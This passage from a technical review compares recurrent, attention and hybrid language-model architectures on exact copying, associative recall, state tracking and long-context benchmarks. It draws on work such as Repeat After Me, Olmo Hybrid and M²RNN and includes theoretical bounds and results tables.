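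Hartl and colleagues, who include developers of xLSTM, attribute its lead on code to better state tracking and counting, but another of their experiments complicates this explanation. They converted a pretrained Transformer into several recurrent hybrids. The xLSTM hybrid, whose recurrent layers were all mLSTM, averaged 76.8% on four code benchmarks, compared with 75.5% for Gated DeltaNet and 75.6% when β could go up to 2. Since mLSTM has no hidden-to-hidden connections, the nonlinear recurrence inherited from the LSTM can't explain this lead. Allowing β up to 2 also made almost no difference to the average, although it matters a lot for permutations.

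## Exact recall, copying and models that combine both mechanisms

A recurrent network needs little memory for state tracking because the current state is small however long the history is. Attention has the advantage when a task requires access to the history itself.

### How much a fixed state can hold

Suppose a recurrent network reads n random tokens from a vocabulary of V and must then repeat them. A state of b bits has at most 2ᵇ possible values, and there are Vⁿ possible sequences. If two sequences leave the network in the same state, it gives the same output for both and gets at least one of them wrong. It can therefore copy at most 2ᵇ sequences, and copying all of them requires

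b ≥ n log₂ V

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove that a network with a fixed-size state, such as an LSTM, can't copy all strings of a given length if those strings hold more bits than its state. Adding weights or computation per update doesn't remove this limit. For example, a network with a two-bit state can copy at most four of the eight three-bit strings. Each missing bit halves the maximum share of strings the network can copy, so a network whose state is ten bits too small can copy at most one in 1,024.

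With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token takes 15.6 bits, so a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold about 2,050 tokens. Current models have much larger states. One Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid stores 552,960 16-bit numbers, or 8.8 million bits, which is enough for about 530,000 tokens from the model's vocabulary of roughly 100,000. The bound rules out exact copying only for sequences longer than these, so it cannot explain why a recurrent model fails on a few hundred tokens.

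The bound doesn't limit a Transformer in the same way, because its store of keys and values grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer Transformer that finds where the last k tokens it has output appear in the original, then outputs the token that followed them there. An induction head does this with k = 1. The method can go wrong only if some run of k tokens occurs twice. In a random sequence of n tokens from a vocabulary of size V, the probability of such a repeat is below n²/Vᵏ, which is less than 0.8% for 300 random letters and runs of five.

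### Copying experiments in 2024

Jelassi and colleagues then tested whether networks learn to copy. They trained Transformers and Mamba, an early linear recurrent network, with about 160 million parameters each. Their LSTM had 40 million parameters because they could not train a larger one successfully.

To learn to copy strings of up to 300 random letters, the Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. The LSTM learned to copy shorter strings but failed on these, even when scored letter by letter. In a second experiment, all the models trained on strings of up to 50 letters until they copied them perfectly. On longer strings, the accuracy of the LSTM and Mamba dropped to zero almost immediately, while that of the Transformers fell gradually. One Transformer stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters. Some of its heads could attend only to the last few tokens, while others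 could attend to the whole text and used no positional encoding.

That Transformer seems to have learned the lookup method. Its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers planted a repeated run of up to four letters in the string, but it dropped when the run had five or more, as expected if the model looks up about five letters at a time.

Performance also depends on whether the query comes before or after the string. In one task, the model read a string, then a short run of letters from it, and had to output the letters that followed that run. Mamba and the LSTM did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When the run came first, they were perfect at every length tested, because they could ignore the string until the run appeared in it.

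Pretrained Mamba models showed the same weakness. They predicted ordinary text slightly better than Pythia Transformers of similar size. But when the prompt contained a phone book of at least 70 entries, the smallest Pythia model (410 million parameters) looked up numbers more accurately than the largest Mamba model (2.8 billion). The large Mamba models also copied ordinary text worse than the smallest Pythia, although their states had enough bits to store it. Shuffling the words, which makes a text harder to compress, reduced Mamba's copying accuracy more than Pythia's. The largest Mamba model copied none of the 300-token shuffled texts correctly.

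### Associative recall in 2026

In associative recall, a text lists key-value pairs, and the model must give the matching value when a key appears again. Moving a whole pair doesn't change the answers, but swapping two values does, so the task is order-sensitive.

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how many random pairs a linear recurrent network can learn to recall. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, plain linear attention and DeltaNet recalled about S/32 pairs, where S is how many numbers the state holds. For linear attention, changing the number of parameters while keeping S fixed made little difference. Ordinary attention solved every setting in this comparison.

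Thirty-two numbers per pair is far more than the counting bound requires. Each value came from a set of 4,096 tokens and so carries 12 bits, which would fit into a single 16-bit number. Accuracy also declined smoothly as the number of pairs increased. The pairs probably interfere with each other long before the state runs out of bits.

Even so, one layer can recall thousands of pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto used the ratio for a larger vocabulary, S/36, to predict that one layer of the size they used in language models could recall about 3,600 pairs. They trained such layers on texts of about 16,000 tokens with 4,096 pairs. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 of them and linear attention recalled 3,018.

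Other recent results also show that the size of the state matters, but they conflict on how well some models do. According to *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), softmax Transformers can hold all the pairs, while Gated DeltaNet gets worse once there are more pairs than it can store. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), the accuracy of gated linear attention rose steadily with the size of its state, and full attention stayed at 99.9% or above. Plain linear attention did poorly there with 16 or more pairs, although it was among the best recurrent designs in Lindqvist and Orvieto's tests. *Constant-Memory Recall* (2026) reports the opposite ranking, in which a model with a fixed matrix state scored 99.9% and a Transformer scored about 3%, close to chance. The Transformer did no better with an unlimited cache, so it must have failed to learn the task rather than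 run out of memory.

Lindqvist and Orvieto also trained language models with about 340 million parameters on ordinary text. They looked at rare two-token sequences that had already occurred in the same text, where the second token is predictable from the earlier occurrence. These second tokens made up only 1.7% of the text. On them, the loss of four linear recurrent models was 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than with ordinary attention, while on all other tokens the difference was at most 0.04. (A nat is the unit of loss based on natural logarithms.)

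The gap was widest, at 0.52 to 0.85 nats, when a rare token reappeared at least 512 tokens later and followed the same token as before. In those cases, the recurrent models gave the correct token roughly half the probability that the attention model did. The gap was at most 0.20 nats when the rare token followed a different token. Attention's advantage is therefore mainly in finding an exact match far back in the text.

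A test with questions showed the same thing. The researchers replaced the answer in a document with another one and checked whether the model gave the replacement. The attention model did so in 16.4% of cases and Kimi Delta Attention in 14.4% when given the original question. The rates rose to 73.8% and 60.3% when the models were given the four words that preceded the answer in the document.

Part of the gap comes from training. After standard training, the attention model could copy text from its context, but a representative linear model could not reliably. The linear model learned to copy long passages when the researchers fine-tuned it on that task. In another experiment, they changed only the last fifth of the linear model's ordinary training, repeating sentences within a text and giving more weight to tokens that benefit from distant context. The linear model then matched the loss of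 an attention model with standard training on distant repeats of rare sequences, though its predictions of ordinary text got slightly worse.

### Hybrid models

A hybrid model uses both mechanisms. Olmo Hybrid, which the Allen Institute for AI and its partners presented in April 2026, alternates three recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers with one attention layer. Its recurrent layers allow an update strength β of up to 2, unlike those of two other hybrids, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear.

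Merrill and colleagues compare how much memory one layer needs while generating text, with 16-bit numbers:

| Layer | Memory |
|---|---|
| Attention over 32,768 tokens, 32 key-value heads | 512 MiB |
| Attention over 32,768 tokens, 8 key-value heads | 128 MiB |
| Attention over the last 4,096 tokens, 8 key-value heads | 16 MiB |
| Gated DeltaNet in Olmo Hybrid | 1.05 MiB |

The hybrid's total memory still grows with the text, because a quarter of its layers keep a full cache.

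Among models with 1 billion parameters, hybrids with three recurrent layers per attention layer did best, though not by much. They scored 0.669 bits per byte on a set of benchmark texts (lower is better), compared with 0.674 for hybrids with one recurrent layer per attention layer, 0.675 for those with seven, 0.677 for pure Gated DeltaNet and 0.682 for the Transformer. Spreading the attention layers through the network worked slightly better than putting most of them in the middle.

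### State-based recall

Merrill and colleagues define a task, state-based recall, that needs both mechanisms. The input is a list of n bits, then five variables that each point to a position in the list, then a series of swaps between the variables. The model must output the bit that the first variable points to after the swaps.

For example, suppose that in the list 0, 1, 1, 0, a initially points to position 2 and b to position 4, so the bit for a is 1. After a and b swap, a points to position 4, so the bit for a is 0. Code often follows this pattern, as when a program changes an index several times and then uses it to read from a list.

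A hybrid model can solve the task with its recurrent and attention layers in either order. The recurrent layers can first work out where each variable points, and attention then looks up the bit. Alternatively, attention can look up all five bits first, and the recurrent layers then apply the swaps to them.

The theorem states that a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet (β up to 2) and averaging hard attention can solve the task at every length, while no fixed-depth Transformer and no recurrent network can. It allows each number about log n bits. The two impossibility results have different grounds:

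- **Transformer.** If the list is 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, the answer shows whether the first variable ended up with the first position. This is a version of the five-object word problem, so the result depends on the unproven assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.
- **Recurrent network.** Without the swaps, the task is to look up any one of n bits after reading them all. That takes n bits of state, and a recurrent network whose numbers have log n bits has too few for long lists. This part needs no assumption.

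Merrill and colleagues trained four-layer models on short programs to test whether training produces such solutions. The hybrids had three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 128 updates, 128 bits, or both.

| Model | State tracking | Recall | State-based recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Transformer | 23.0 | 96.5 | 54.3 |
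| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | 22.3 | 67.2 | 57.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | 100 | 67.6 | 63.7 |
| Hybrid, β up to 1 | 36.3 | 100 | 57.0 |
| Hybrid, β up to 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The theorem predicts this ranking, but it doesn't explain the failures at these sizes. The Transformer got only 51% of state-tracking questions right with four updates, which four layers should be able to handle. Gated DeltaNet had trouble recalling 128 bits, although each layer's state contains at least 16,384 numbers. Both look like failures of learning. The scores come from the best run for each model, so they don't show how reliably training succeeds.

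### Less written reasoning

A Transformer can compensate for its limits in state tracking by writing out intermediate steps. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) proves that a hybrid sometimes doesn't need these steps. In the paper's task, the model reads n bits and then a position j. It must output bit j if the string has an even number of 1s, and the opposite of bit j if the number is odd. For 1011 and position 2, the answer is 1, because bit 2 is 0 and the string has three 1s.

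With a fixed number of bits for each stored value, the three designs differ as follows:

| Model | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet and two attention layers | No written reasoning |
| Attention layers only | Written reasoning that grows at least as fast as some power of the input's length |
| Gated DeltaNet layers only | At least n − 1 bits of state, however much it writes |

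The recurrent layer of the hybrid tracks whether the count is odd, and attention retrieves the bit. A pure attention model with fixed precision can't compute the parity of long strings without writing out intermediate steps. The four-layer Transformer described earlier can compute parity because the values in its positional encoding grow with the length of the string, which fixed precision doesn't allow.

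Writing out its reasoning doesn't overcome the pure recurrent model's memory limit, because everything it writes depends only on the question and its state after reading the string. If two strings leave it in the same state, it will write the same reasoning for both when asked the same question. The strings give at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ different lists of answers to the n possible questions, and the state has to be different for each list.

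Unlike the theorem on state-based recall, these results don't depend on an unproven assumption, because the limit on circuits for parity has been proved. They do depend on how the model rounds. Steifer lets some sums inside a layer use extra precision, and gives the model each bit twice so that a Gated DeltaNet with β up to 1 can count through rounding. His proof is about what the models can represent, and he did not train any of them.

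### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

Merrill and colleagues compared Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3, the Transformer of the same size. During pretraining, the hybrid reached Olmo 3's final accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens. It reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer. On RULER, the test of long-context models, it scored 85.0 with 64,000 tokens of text, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3. (A second evaluation in the same paper gives Olmo 3 only 67.8.)

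The comparison is confounded because Gated DeltaNet replaced Olmo 3's sliding-window attention layers, not its full-attention layers. Sliding-window layers make up three quarters of Olmo 3's layers, and in them a token can attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. The experiment therefore shows that recurrent layers work better than sliding-window layers in this design, but not that a hybrid beats a Transformer with full attention in every layer, which would have direct access to all earlier tokens.

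The RULER scores at different lengths are consistent with this concern. At 4,000 tokens, when the window covers almost the whole text, Olmo 3 was ahead by about three points, but the hybrid led from 8,000 tokens on. The later stages of training also differed somewhat. For example, the hybrid used twice the batch size and a slightly different mixture of data. These differences affect the RULER scores but not the 49% saving, which comes from pretraining.

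Better state tracking also seems unlikely to explain the hybrid's lead on ordinary text. Among hybrids with 1 billion parameters, limiting β to 1 gave 0.667 bits per byte and allowing it to reach 2 gave 0.669, which is nearly the same. After pretraining, Olmo Hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on code (17.1 against 19.6), where state-based recall should be useful. After further training, it scored slightly higher (32.9 against 32.1).

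### Attention without positional encoding in hybrids

A recurrent layer processes tokens in order, so the states it passes to an attention layer can already contain information about position. The attention layers in a hybrid model may therefore not need a separate positional encoding.

Merrill and colleagues tried two ways of preparing Olmo Hybrid for longer texts. YaRN keeps rotary encoding and adapts it to greater lengths. DroPE removes the encoding late in training, and the model then continues training on long texts without it. The table gives the RULER scores.

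| Tokens | Olmo 3, YaRN | Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | Olmo Hybrid, DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| 8K | 89.3 | 91.3 | 89.8 |
| 16K | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 32K | 78.9 | 84.7 | 86.2 |
| 64K | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

Removing rotary encoding lowered scores by up to 1.6 points on texts of up to 16,000 tokens but raised them by 8.1 points at 64,000 tokens. A model without rotary encoding does not have to extend rotation angles beyond the lengths it was first trained on.

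Merrill and colleagues hypothesize that DroPE should suit hybrids because the recurrent layers take over marking position. However, they report no score for Olmo 3 with its positional encoding removed. That test would matter because the causal mask also provides information about order.

In *M2RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion parameters on texts of 4,096 tokens. Their hybrids, like those in StateBench, had no positional encoding from the start. On LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet averaged 23.1, while a Transformer with rotary encoding averaged 11.2. The two models differ in their layers as well as their encoding, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two either.

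### The return of non-linear recurrence

Mishra and colleagues also revived the kind of recurrence that the LSTM uses. They argue that older non-linear networks fell behind in language modelling mainly because their states were too small. Their M²RNN, from March 2026, therefore combines a non-linear update with a matrix as its state:

Z_t = tanh(H_{t-1} W + k_t v_tᵀ)

H_t = f_t H_{t-1} + (1 − f_t) Z_t

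Here H is the state, W is a learned matrix, and f_t is a forget gate between 0 and 1. M²RNN writes new content to the state as linear attention does, but because of the tanh, each step needs the result of the one before, as in an LSTM. Unlike an LSTM's gates, the forget gate depends only on the current token, so all its values can be computed in advance.

An experiment on models with 410 million parameters separated the effect of the gate from that of the larger state. The vector version's state held 1,360 numbers, and the matrix version's held 86,016.

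| State | Perplexity without forget gate | Perplexity with forget gate |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | 33.45 | 26.95 |
| Matrix | 26.41 | 22.97 |

On this Wikipedia text, the gate alone helped almost as much as the larger state. Enlarging the state without adding parameters also improved recall, raising average accuracy on six retrieval tests from 19.8% to 27.1%.

They then trained larger models with 7 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which are active for each token. The hybrids have one attention layer for every seven recurrent layers. The last column shows results on FDA, one of the six retrieval tests, in which models must find specific facts in documents.

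| Model | Perplexity | Retrieval, average of six tests | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14.80 | 25.2 | 5.2 |
| M²RNN | 13.80 | 37.9 | 27.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.89 | 42.2 | 32.4 |
| Transformer | 14.94 | 45.5 | 67.0 |
| Hybrid, Gated DeltaNet | 13.51 | 51.4 | 67.1 |
| Hybrid, Gated DeltaNet and one M²RNN layer | 13.07 | 54.2 | 73.1 |
| Hybrid, M²RNN | 13.00 | 55.6 | 78.0 |

The GRU, the model most similar to the LSTM in this comparison, predicted text slightly better than the Transformer but was far worse at retrieval. M²RNN closed much of the retrieval gap but still scored below Gated DeltaNet, whose state is three times as large. The Transformer's lead over Gated DeltaNet comes entirely from FDA and another document-extraction test. In both tests, the prompt closely resembles the wording of the document, and Lindqvist and Orvieto found that attention helps most in such cases.

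Non-linear layers are slow to train, so it is practical to use only a few in a model. Replacing one Gated DeltaNet layer in the hybrid with an M²RNN layer reduced training speed by at most 6% and gave most of the improvement in the table. It also raised the LongBench average from 23.1 to 30.4. But the benefit depends on the rest of the model. In a hybrid based on Mamba-2, one M²RNN layer lowered the LongBench average from 18.8 to 13.1, while five raised it to 22.7.
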